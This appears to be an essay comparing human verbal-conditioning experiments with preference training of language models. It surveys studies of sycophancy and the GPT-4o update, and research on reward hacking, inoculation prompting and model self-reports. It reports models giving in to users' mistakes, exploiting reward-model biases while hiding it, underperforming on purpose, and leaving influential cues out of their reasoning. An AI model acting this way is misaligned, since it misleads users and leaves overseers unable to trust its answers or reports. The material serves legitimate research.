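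Researchers also still disagree about whether Pavlovian (classical) conditioning can occur without awareness. In *Unconscious Conditioning*, Greenwald and De Houwer (2017) reported learning from masked letters shown less than a tenth of a second before a word. *I Think, Therefore Eyeblink* found no conditioned blinking in people unaware that a signal predicted a puff of air, but much more conditioned blinking after the experimenters told people about the connection.

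### From a twitch to an agreement

Hefferline chose the thumb twitch because it was hard to make on purpose. If the result is sound, consequences can change what people do even when thinking about it doesn't help. Agreeing with someone is easy to do on purpose, so thinking helps a great deal in conversation. A man who suspects that his boss likes to hear "you're right" can say it in the next sentence, and will probably do so long before reinforcement has had time to slowly strengthen the response. The experiments of Levin and DeNike suggest that guesses of this kind account for most of the change when people can work out the rule.

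The responses also differed. Hefferline rewarded the same small contraction of the same muscle each time, whereas the opinion interviews had no single movement or word to strengthen, because their statements were worded both for and against a position. A twitch experiment therefore gives no reason to think that a reinforcer can strengthen someone's tendency to favor one side if they haven't grasped which answers support it.

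The masked symbols are even less like ordinary conversation. A listener's nod is visible, and a speaker who misses its connection with what was just said has failed to pay attention or to link the two. Failure to learn from a masked symbol flashed for a fraction of a second is therefore poor evidence that people can't learn from nods they see but don't think about.

The double-agent interview comes much closer, because the interviewer was talking to someone, could hear his own words and was watching for the movement that changed them. But he had little reason to care which of two prompts he used. People also have little reason to care about many small signs of agreement. They seldom choose between "yeah" and "right", or decide how often to nod, and a companion's reactions could plausibly alter such habits without either person noticing. Someone might come to sound much more agreeable this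 way without accepting any of the other person's opinions.

Rosenfeld and Baer's procedure could test whether the effect extends to opinions. The interviewer would still believe that he was conditioning the interviewee's movements, but the interviewee would make the movement only when the interviewer endorsed one side of an issue. The interviewer's opinions might shift toward that side, and shift back when the rule was reversed, while he still attributed his success to something other than the opinions he expressed. It would then be much harder to argue that people agree only when they have worked out that agreement is wanted.

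## Experiments on language models trained on approval

In the experiments on people, psychologists had to infer how hearing "good" affected the speaker. Developers of language models know part of this in advance because they write the rule that turns approval into a change in behaviour. They can also train two identical copies of a model and reward opposite behaviours in each, which is impossible with people.

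### How preference training works

A language model writes by repeatedly picking a probable next word, and the probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first adjust the weights by having the model predict a huge quantity of text, which produces a base model. In supervised fine-tuning, they then train it to imitate example answers written by people or by other models. Preference training usually comes next, and its standard form has three steps:

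1. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The raters may be people or another language model.
2. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. The larger the gap between two scores, the more likely raters should be to choose the higher-scoring answer.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

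Some developers skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on the raters' choices, a method called direct preference optimisation.

Developers usually also penalise the model for moving far from its starting probabilities. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard formula for where such training would end up if it worked perfectly (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the best-known kind of preference training):

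New probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ penalty weight)

The sign ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, and the model agrees half the time and corrects the user the other half. Agreeing earns 0.1 more reward than correcting, and the penalty has a weight of 0.05. Training multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(0.1/0.05), or about 7.4. The odds were even before training, so they are now 7.4 to 1, and the model agrees 88% of the time.

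The bias behind this could be tiny. In the most common type of reward model, a reward gap of 0.1 means that raters choose the agreeing answer 52.5% of the time. No rater would notice so small a preference in themselves, but training on it can produce a model that agrees about seven times in eight.

The result also depends on how often the model agreed before training. A model that started at 1% would end up agreeing 7% of the time, because it rarely produces the answer that earns more. With a penalty ten times heavier, the first model would end up at 55%. If correcting the user earned the extra 0.1 instead, agreement would fall to 12%, so the method itself does not favour agreement. Real training also stops short of the formula's result, because the formula assumes unlimited ratings and a perfect algorithm.

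In principle, this training is close to automatic strengthening, because none of its steps requires the model to represent the rule that agreement earns more reward. A rater can favour agreeable answers without noticing, the reward model produces only a number, and the algorithm uses that number to adjust the weights.

The trained model may still contain such a rule, because the formula specifies only the probabilities that training aims for, not how the model produces them. A general tendency to side with the user might be the easiest way to raise the score across thousands of prompts.

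### How far raters favour agreement

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to find out whether raters reward agreement. They first showed that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were all sycophantic. For example, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged its answers.

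They then examined 15,000 pairs of answers that people had rated for helpfulness. A language model labelled each pair for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's views. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, which is a small effect, but a change of only 2.5 points was enough in the worked example.

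Raters may also reward agreement because they don't know the truth. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and asked people to choose between a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception and a helpful one that corrected it. People usually chose the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to spot. These raters were judging somebody else's mistake, so the wrong answers didn't flatter them. Some raters probably chose the wrong answer because they found it convincing.

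Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded answers from three collections of human ratings and checked whether agreeing with the user was warranted. The preferred and rejected answers were equally agreeable in most pairs from two of the collections and in 40% of pairs from the third. When one answer was more agreeable, raters chose it about 59% of the time in two collections and 52.5% of the time in the third.

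Much of this preference appeared where the user was right, so agreeing was appropriate. Where the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, still favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points. Raters in Community Alignment, a project that recruited people in five countries, slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple story that people teach models to flatter them.

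That is a fair description of the raters, but a weak preference can still have a large effect. Even the 52.5% in Community Alignment corresponds to a reward gap of 0.1. The comparison is rough because the more agreeable answers may also have been better in other ways, and a reward model may learn to score those qualities instead.

Shapira and colleagues measured the gap in reward between agreeing with a user's wrong answer and correcting it. For each question, they had a model write 64 replies of each kind and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for 30–40% of the questions. They then picked the highest-scoring of several replies to each question. As the number of replies to choose from grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement scored higher and fell on the others, as their theory predicts.

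### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its ChatGPT assistant. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a second explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

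Invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores a correction 0.1 higher than agreement, while thumbs-up ratings score agreement 0.3 higher than a correction. If the ratings make up 10% of the total, correcting the user scores 0.06 higher overall. If they make up 40%, agreeing scores 0.06 higher. With the penalty weight from the earlier example, a model that started out agreeing 50% of the time would end up agreeing 23% of the time in the first case and 77% in the second, although neither signal has changed.

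OpenAI's tests missed the problem partly because they relied on approval too. A small group of users tried the update first and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

This well-known episode is only limited evidence that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings made the model more agreeable. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, and called its explanation an early assessment. To show that the ratings were responsible, OpenAI would have had to train the same update without them and publish the comparison.

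### Experiments that changed the reward

Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a controlled experiment of this kind. They used another language model to write scoring instructions for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony. Their request didn't mention sycophancy, but some of the instructions rewarded it. The instructions for supportiveness, for instance, favoured answers that "validate their views". For each value, the researchers trained one copy of a small Llama model with instructions that emphasised the value and another with instructions that emphasised its opposite.

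After 1,000 training steps, the copies rewarded for the value agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test conversations on average, compared with 36.9% for the others. The gap was small, but it appeared for all 20 values and had grown steadily from 0.3 points at step 10. The researchers had picked these values because they were likely to have this effect. When they picked 20 at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

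In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data and a copy of the model from each stage of training. They asked it 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged each answer with remarks such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time afterwards.

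Judged by their content, the rated pairs of answers mostly rewarded correcting users rather than agreeing with their mistakes. Blank and colleagues found only 11 pairs, out of about 260,000, in which a user corrected a fact, and in none of them did the preferred answer give in to a mistaken user. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred only 11% of the time.

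The cause seems to have been which model wrote the answers. In about half of the pairs, a large model had written every preferred answer and a much smaller one every rejected answer. The large model happened to be 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in when challenged. Training OLMo 3 on only these pairs brought its rate of giving in to 35%. When the researchers swapped the labels so that the small model's answers were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%.

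Training seems to have made OLMo 3 behave more like the larger model in general, including in one way that didn't appear in the pairs. Deleting the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible did not remove the effect. The effect was weaker when the model learned only to imitate the preferred answers, without the rejected ones for contrast.

### When training did not increase sycophancy

Preference training often leaves the rate of sycophancy about the same. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models before and after preference training. The table gives rounded percentages of sycophantic answers.

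| Test | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when the user argues | 53 → 48 | 61 → 64 | 51 → 45 |
| Takes the user's side on a matter of opinion | 92 → 92 | 80 → 82 | 85 → 92 |
| Validates or indulges the user when giving advice | 77 → 74 | 84 → 88 | 75 → 74 |

Sycophancy rose in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Most of the sycophancy was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Sharma and colleagues had similarly found that Claude 2 was sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began, although some forms of sycophancy then increased.

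Approval may still have had an effect at an earlier stage. Other language models wrote much of the fine-tuning data, and many of them had been through preference training. A new model that imitates their answers could pick up the effects of approval without receiving any itself. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

The studies also had different results for OLMo 3. Blank and colleagues found that preference training more than tripled its odds of giving up a correct answer, while Yang and colleagues found an increase of only about 15%. The tests may explain the difference, since one used short multiple-choice answers and brief challenges, and the other used maths and medical questions with increasingly elaborate arguments. But both groups found that the odds fell for Tülu 3. Its developers had drawn the preferred and rejected answers from a varied pool of models.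 When Blank and colleagues replaced those answers with ones from the same large and small models as before, sycophancy more than doubled.

Some of the remaining disagreement comes from treating shifting towards a suggested answer and giving in to a user's objection as the same behaviour. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that even base models shift towards an answer suggested in the question, and shift further if the suggestion comes from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. But base models mostly kept their answers when a user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every model with further training gave up correct answers more often than its base model. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*,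 also found that base models generally give in much less.

This second behaviour had already appeared by the end of supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then made it more common in OLMo 2 and less common in Tülu 3. The experiments with changed rewards show that approval can produce sycophancy, but a model's sycophancy doesn't necessarily come from approval.

### Praise during a chat

When a user types "great answer", the words become part of the text the model reads before writing its next reply, but the model's weights stay the same. The words stop having an effect when the chat ends, unless the assistant saves them to a memory or the developer later trains on the chat. A thumbs-up doesn't affect the current reply, but OpenAI used such ratings to train the next version.

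Psychologists studying people struggled to separate the effect of approval as a reinforcer from its effect as information. Researchers can rule out reinforcement in a language model by keeping its weights fixed.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph description of the user before a question, without praising or rewarding anything. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21 in GPT-4o Mini. A description of somebody else made little difference, so the models were apparently using the information about the user.

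A long personal conversation also increased agreement by about two points, even when it came from a different person, so information about the user's views isn't the whole explanation. A long exchange about maths and science slightly reduced agreement. Perhaps personal conversation makes agreeable replies more likely whoever the user is.

Praising a language model in a chat doesn't seem to affect it the way training on approval does. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) tested six models that saw earlier attempts at a task together with the reward each attempt had earned. The models mainly imitated the attempts and were largely insensitive to the rewards. If that extends to ordinary conversation, a user who praises an agreeable reply may get more like it partly because the model can copy the reply from earlier in the chat. However, the experiments used standard prompts and explicit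 rewards, and a friendly "well done" gives the model more information about the user than a score does.

The effect of a remark in a chat also depends on earlier training. Yao and colleagues gave models the sentence "I think the answer is B" (or another letter) either with the question or after the model had answered. The sentence changed between 12% and 52% of the trained models' correct answers when it came with the question, and between 61% and 100% when it came as a reply. Several models changed answers they had strongly preferred almost as often as ones they had barely preferred. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, since a model weighing the remark as evidence should have kept its strongly preferred answers more often.

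### Comparing the procedures

The experiments on people and the training of models both use approval, but they differ in almost everything else.

| | Experiments on people | Preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of approval | About 6 "goods" in a short opinion interview, 27 or more in Taffel's task | Often tens or hundreds of thousands of rated pairs |
| Who approves | The listener | Raters or another model, usually in other conversations |
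| Response class | Chosen by the experimenter | Whatever separates preferred from rejected answers |
| When approval stops | The behaviour often declines within minutes | The behaviour stays until someone retrains the model |

Blank and colleagues needed at least 75,000 pairs to make OLMo 3 as sycophantic as the completed preference training had made it. The pairs covered many topics, and rewarding agreement directly might take far fewer. Still, Verplanck saw people reach a high rate of chin-tapping after one reinforcement. A model changes that quickly when it reads something new in a chat, so the short human experiments seem closer to giving a model information than to training it. A behaviourist could reply that the students had already received twenty years of approval, and that those years are what should be compared with the model's training.

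In the opinion interviews, people moved towards the view of the person who was saying "good". But a model that agrees with a user has usually never received approval from that user, and its raters may not even share the user's opinion. Shapira and colleagues suspect that models become more sycophantic when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers, because such raters believe the mistakes in their own prompts, but they haven't tested this.

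Greenspoon deliberately reinforced plural nouns, but developers don't normally mean to reinforce agreement. They ask for the better answer, and the model may learn something else that goes with it. Salzinger's speakers also learned something that went with what was reinforced, but they had said the words that earned approval. OLMo 3 became more likely to give in even though it had not done so in the training examples.

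The usual test for conditioning in people is to withdraw the reinforcer, but this doesn't work on a finished model because its weights no longer change. Developers can change the reward and train the model again, or go back to an old copy, as OpenAI did. Swapping the labels for OLMo 3 was a strong test of whether the reward mattered, but it compared two separately trained copies. It therefore didn't show how quickly a single model would unlearn what it had learned, whereas Rosenfeld and Baer's seven reversals did show this for one person.

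Shapira and colleagues propose changing the reward just enough to stop sycophancy from rising. In the worked example, developers would subtract 0.1 from the score of any answer that agreed with the user's mistake, and sycophancy would stay at 50%. Developers would need to detect such answers reliably, which is hard when users only hint at what they believe.

### Instructions that change what training teaches

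In several experiments, the same murmur or "good" affected people differently depending on what they believed about it. Inoculation prompting similarly changes the effect of training on a language model. During training, developers add an instruction that asks for the behaviour they don't want, and they leave it out when people use the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Gemma 2B, on examples in which a user proposed the right answer to a maths problem and the reply praised the user, confirmed the answer and worked through the problem. Because the user was always right, the model could match these examples by agreeing every time, much as Greenspoon's speakers could get murmurs by following a wrong rule. After ordinary training, Gemma also confirmed wrong answers. When the training prompts included a statement that the user was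 correct, it confirmed wrong answers less often, usually with a small loss of accuracy on these problems.

A likely reason is that the instruction already makes the model agree, so training has less agreement to add. Consistent with this, instructions that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training tended to protect better against it afterwards. The wording also mattered, with "Behave as if the above solution is correct" working much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Instructions to praise the user reduced later praise, but most did nothing to stop the model from confirming wrong answers.

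Gemma learned by imitating examples, so this experiment did not involve a reward. MacDiarmid and colleagues tested the idea with rewards the same year, in models that learned reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring). The models then began to misbehave in other ways too. According to *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), telling the models during training that such hacking was acceptable removed the wider misbehaviour, even when they were still rewarded for hacking and learned to do it.

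*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since used the method to train some of its Claude models, though it only partly prevents reward hacking itself. The unwanted behaviour can also come back. Tan and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The models behaved well by default, but misbehaved when told they were evil, and to some degree when told only that they wrote code. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that harmless prompts could trigger misbehaviour in GPT-4.1 after the same kind of training.

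Training had tied the behaviour to a cue, which a behaviourist would call a discriminative stimulus, and similar cues brought the behaviour back. The instruction's content must matter too, since Wichers and colleagues found that irrelevant instructions such as "Answer in English" gave poor protection. If the cue were the full explanation, any fixed instruction should work equally well, because the model would learn to misbehave only when that instruction was present. Riché and Warncke later attributed part of the effect to having any fixed prompt during training, according to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*.

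## What language models report about behaviour they were trained into

Psychologists asked participants what the experimenter had been rewarding, and researchers can ask a language model a similar question. A model that agrees too readily might be able to describe the tendency ("I give in when users object") or what training had rewarded ("raters preferred answers that agreed"). Either description would count as awareness if "awareness" means only accurate knowledge that the model can report, as it does here. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether language models have experiences, and these tests cannot settle the question.

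A model has a source of information that Greenspoon's students lacked. Its training text includes a great deal about language models and their habit of flattering people, so it could call itself sycophantic without knowing anything about itself in particular. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic first published in 2025, Lindsey (2026) sets four conditions that would exclude such cases:

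- The report is accurate.
- The report is grounded, meaning that it would change if the thing it describes changed.
- The model has not worked out the answer by reading its own earlier output.
- The model represents the state as its own before putting it into words. A model that produces the word "love" only because something pushed it towards that word does not qualify.

The report "I tend to agree with users" is true of many models, but it isn't grounded if a copy of the model trained to be stubborn would say the same thing. Blank and colleagues' two copies of OLMo 3, trained with opposite labels, would be suitable for testing this. The fourth condition is much harder to test, and Lindsey offers only indirect evidence for it. Shanks and St. John's criteria are still needed, because a report can meet all four conditions and leave out most of what the model knows.

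### Describing a tendency that nobody named

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on examples that showed a behaviour without naming it. In separate tasks, models learned to prefer a 50% chance of a large reward to a smaller certain one, to write code with security holes, and to get a user to say a secret word, such as "ring", without using it themselves. Nobody trained the models to describe themselves, but they could often state what they had learned to do.

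Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used the same three tasks with open models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. After fine-tuning, the models' answers matched their training 100% of the time for risk, 82% for code and about 70% for the secret words. Many of the questions were short, such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" Another asked which of ten listed words the model wanted the user to say.

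These models did far better than most of Greenspoon's students, but their task was easier because their training repeated one behaviour and some of the questions listed the possible answers. They had also learned from examples rather than rewards, so they could describe how their behaviour had changed, but there was no link between behaviour and reward for them to report.

There is some evidence that models' descriptions of their trained behaviour reflect how they actually behave. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that made it more harmful and then on data that reversed the effect. The harmful versions rated themselves as significantly more harmful than the original and repaired versions did. But a model that has learned to give bad answers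 may also give bad answers about itself, so the ratings could be another example of the trained behaviour rather than an accurate description of it.

### Asking about sycophancy itself

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how often nine models abandoned a correct answer after a user objected, in a range of academic subjects. They also asked each model to predict its own rate for each subject. The models mostly denied that they would give in at all. Llama 3.3, for example, predicted 0% for every subject.

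The table shows how closely various predictions matched the differences between subjects.

| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with giving in |
|---|---|
| The model's description of itself | 0.03 |
| Its description of AI agents in general | 0.19 |
| Its prediction for itself after seeing the exact questions | 0.37 |
| Its prediction for AI agents in general after seeing the questions | 0.43 |
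| How often other models gave in | 0.67 |

Seeing the questions improved the models' predictions, but they predicted their own behaviour no better than that of AI agents in general. The best predictor of a model's behaviour was the behaviour of other models, and using it requires no self-knowledge.

This test is demanding, because someone who knows they give in easily may have no idea whether they do so more often about law than about chemistry. But the models that predicted 0% also got the easier question wrong, which was whether they give in at all. After Blandfort and Pawar accounted for how other models behaved, the predictions models made about themselves with the questions in view still added a little information about their sycophancy. This may reflect some more specific self-knowledge, or only an ability to tell which questions were hard.

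On six tests of harmful behaviour, the models also predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

Other studies have had mixed results on whether a model can describe itself more accurately than an outsider can. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and its predictions were more accurate than those of a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour. Song and colleagues found no such advantage when they asked models about their own knowledge of grammar.

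### Swayed by a professor

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can study that reasoning as well as replies to direct questions. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer that an expert supposedly favoured. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, the cues changed the models' answers, but the reasoning did not mention them.

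In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In another test, reinforcement learning made the model rely on hints more, but the model mentioned them in its reasoning less than 2% of the time. This test is closer to Greenspoon's experiment, because a reward had changed the behaviour and the model gave almost no sign of it. Unlike Greenspoon's students, though, the models weren't asked, so they would have had to volunteer the information.

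Young ran a larger test, with 12 open models and 498 multiple-choice questions. One hint was that a Stanford professor, an expert in the subject, believed a particular answer, which was always wrong. The models switched to the professor's answer about a third of the time.

How often the models acknowledged the professor depends on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young first searched the reasoning for phrases such as "the professor believes", passing unclear cases to a panel of models, and found an acknowledgement in 97% of the cases where the model had switched. Young also had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion, and by that standard the figure was 54%. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), reports 883 cases that passed only the first test and two that passed only the second.

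The companion paper rightly treats this as a warning against relying on a single scoring method, but the two methods also seem to measure different things. The models' reasoning nearly always showed that they had registered the professor's opinion, but much less often gave it as the reason for the answer. Similarly, some of Hildum and Brown's participants had noticed the interviewer's "good" but did not think it influenced them.

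Users may learn even less, because many products show them little of the reasoning. Across all the hints, a rough keyword search found acknowledgements in about 88% of the models' reasoning but only 29% of their final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young's suggestion that models suppress the acknowledgement seems too strong, because the final answer to a multiple-choice question can be very short, and leaving out something already in the reasoning isn't necessarily concealment.

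A model's reasoning can also be informative when it doesn't mention the cue. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that such reasoning may still faithfully reflect how the model reached its answer. For instance, the professor's opinion might prompt the model to build an argument for it, and that argument might then determine the model's answer. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tested models that handle images as well as text, the reasoning and the final answer were nearly always either both sycophantic or both not. A reader could therefore often spot sycophancy in the reasoning, whether or not the model called it that.

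### Noticing a planted thought

Researchers usually can't check a model's description of itself because they don't know what is happening inside the model. Lindsey addressed this by adding a known signal. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Lindsey recorded the activations for text in capital letters, subtracted those for a comparison text, and added the difference to the model's activations during a later conversation. In that conversation, Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a "thought" and asked whether it noticed one.

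Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought related to loudness or shouting before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the answer. With the best settings, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense, then asked the model about it. The model replied that the word was an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations from just before the word, the model replied that it was intentional. The answer therefore depended on the model's earlier activations as well as on the text, so a researcher can get a model to report an intention that the researcher supplied.

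Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, suspected that models were only detecting that something was odd. They added trials with no injection, where the prompt instead told the model that it was obsessed with some topic. Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 often reported an injected thought on these trials too. When the question offered both explanations, they could not reliably tell a strange prompt from an injection. Singh and colleagues could not access the Claude model's activations and tested open models instead, so Claude might have done better. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) similarly argue in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that models can detect an injection without identifying what was injected.

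If models detect only what is unusual, this ability would not help them report sycophancy, because agreeing with the user is normal for a sycophantic model.

### Questions that miss knowledge or create it

Levin identified more people as aware by asking more questions, and asking a model directly can also fail to reveal what it has detected. Suppose a model is asked whether it detects an injection, and the injection raises the probability of "yes" from 1% to 20%. The model will still answer "no" four times out of five. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that open models usually denied an injection in their answers even though their probabilities showed that they had detected it.

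Researchers can measure how much questioning fails to reveal by training a known behaviour into a model and then asking the model about it, much as Richman and colleagues told half their students the rule. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3, each with a chosen behaviour. They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, that made each copy describe its own behaviour, and attached it to other kinds of models.

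One of these models had learned to exploit the biases of reward models and to hide this. Across 100 questions, it reported two of its 52 behaviours without the adapter and 16 with it. Even with the adapter, it never stated that it was trying to get high scores from a reward model. In the terms of the human studies, it could describe some of its responses but not what linked them to the reinforcer. The adapter's training may partly explain this, because the copies used to train it had mostly learned one behaviour each, with no hidden aim behind it.

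With the adapter attached, models also reported behaviours they didn't have, often ones from the adapter's training. Asking the same questions of models that lack a behaviour shows how far to discount such reports. With the adapter, two models trained to underperform on purpose reported doing something of the kind in 33% of their answers, but comparison models reported the same in 16% of theirs. Kutsyk and Zieliński found in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) that when models with the adapter failed to report a behaviour, they consistently reported a wrong one instead. Their method roughly halved the rate of false reports.

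Sycophancy is usually a side effect of training, which makes it harder to train a model to report than a behaviour someone implanted deliberately. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) studied side effects in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*. They collected 213 models that other people had fine-tuned for various purposes, and trained adapters to report whether each had become safer or riskier. The adapters had some success with unfamiliar models and types of risk. But the researchers measured compliance with harmful requests, and sycophancy might be harder to report.

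Leading questions are a particular problem here because a model that agrees too readily may also agree when asked whether it does this. Claude 1.3 readily admitted to mistakes it hadn't made, so if a user had told it "You only said that to please me", its admission would have been very weak evidence, even if true. The wording around a task can also affect a model's reports. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), a tool description that implied relief changed how unpleasant the model reported its task to be, although the task stayed the same. One remedy is to ask a second question that suggests the opposite, as the pay-television interviewers did when they worded their statements both ways.

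### Reports that training has shaped

Preference training can shape what models write about themselves, much as Krasner and Ullmann warned that experimenters could shape reports of awareness. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found signs that this training affects models' reports in two opposite ways.

Preference training seems to make models' self-reports more accurate. After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo 3.1 claimed to detect injected thoughts more often when there were none than when there were some. After preference training, it almost never made false claims and detected some of the real injections. To improve, the model had to learn from the contrast between preferred and rejected answers, which had also strengthened OLMo 3's sycophancy. Training it only to imitate the preferred answers did not make its reports more accurate.

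Training also seems to teach models to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed the internal pattern that makes Gemma 3 refuse requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its rate of false claims rose from zero to 7.3%. A model's "no" may therefore be a trained habit, which would make it poor evidence that the model has nothing to report.

Training may also give models a standard way of describing themselves. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that models' self-descriptions barely matched how people rated their behaviour. It suggests that training produces a coherent picture of a "helpful assistant" without making the model's behaviour match it. The flattering predictions that Blandfort and Pawar found would fit this explanation.

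Researchers could test whether training a model on answers about itself changes how it describes its behaviour. They could train two copies of a model identically, except for those answers. If the copies then described themselves differently but gave in to users equally often, the difference in their descriptions would come from the answers they were trained on.

Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. This made the models better at predicting their behaviour but also changed it, so their predictions were partly about how they had behaved before the fine-tuning.

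### Whether the report explains the behaviour

Dulany found that people's stated intentions predicted their responses. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 11 language models in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. The models answered a questionnaire about what they intended to do, then did a task based on Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which participants faced pressure to agree with other people's wrong answers.

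When the models completed the questionnaire and the task in one conversation, their stated intentions correlated with their sycophancy at 0.47, about the same as the usual figure for intentions and behaviour in people. When they completed them in separate conversations, the correlation was −0.07. Their stated intentions stayed fairly similar between conversations, but their sycophancy did not.

The questionnaire seems to have changed the models' behaviour. Each version described one of two opposite policies, and models tended to adopt the policy they had just read about. A stated intention can therefore affect what a model does while the statement is still in its context, but this doesn't show that the model had the intention beforehand. Dulany asked about intentions afterwards, so the behaviour could have influenced the answers.

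An accurate report may also have no effect on the behaviour it describes. Bozoukov and colleagues got the self-descriptions without fine-tuning, by adding one fixed pattern to a model's activations, and this worked about as well. The patterns were specific, since the one for insecure code made models describe themselves as risk-takers only about 10% of the time. Perhaps the pattern for risk pushes the model towards risk in general, so that it both takes the gamble and answers "risk" when asked what it prefers. The report would then be accurate and grounded, but the model would not have learned it by observing its choices, and those choices would not depend on the report.

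Shenoy and colleagues also tested 56 models that other researchers had trained to behave badly in various ways and to deny it. These models can behave badly without admitting it, so the behaviour doesn't depend on the admission. But with the adapter attached, 50 of the 56 described their behaviour correctly at least once. The information was apparently still in the models, and it might still have been influencing what they did.

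To find out whether a model's knowledge of its behaviour contributes to that behaviour, researchers would have to remove the knowledge, leave the rest of the model unchanged and see whether the behaviour continued. This would work only if the model stored the knowledge separately from whatever produces the behaviour. In the risk-taking models, a single pattern may produce both the report and the behaviour, in which case removing one would remove the other.
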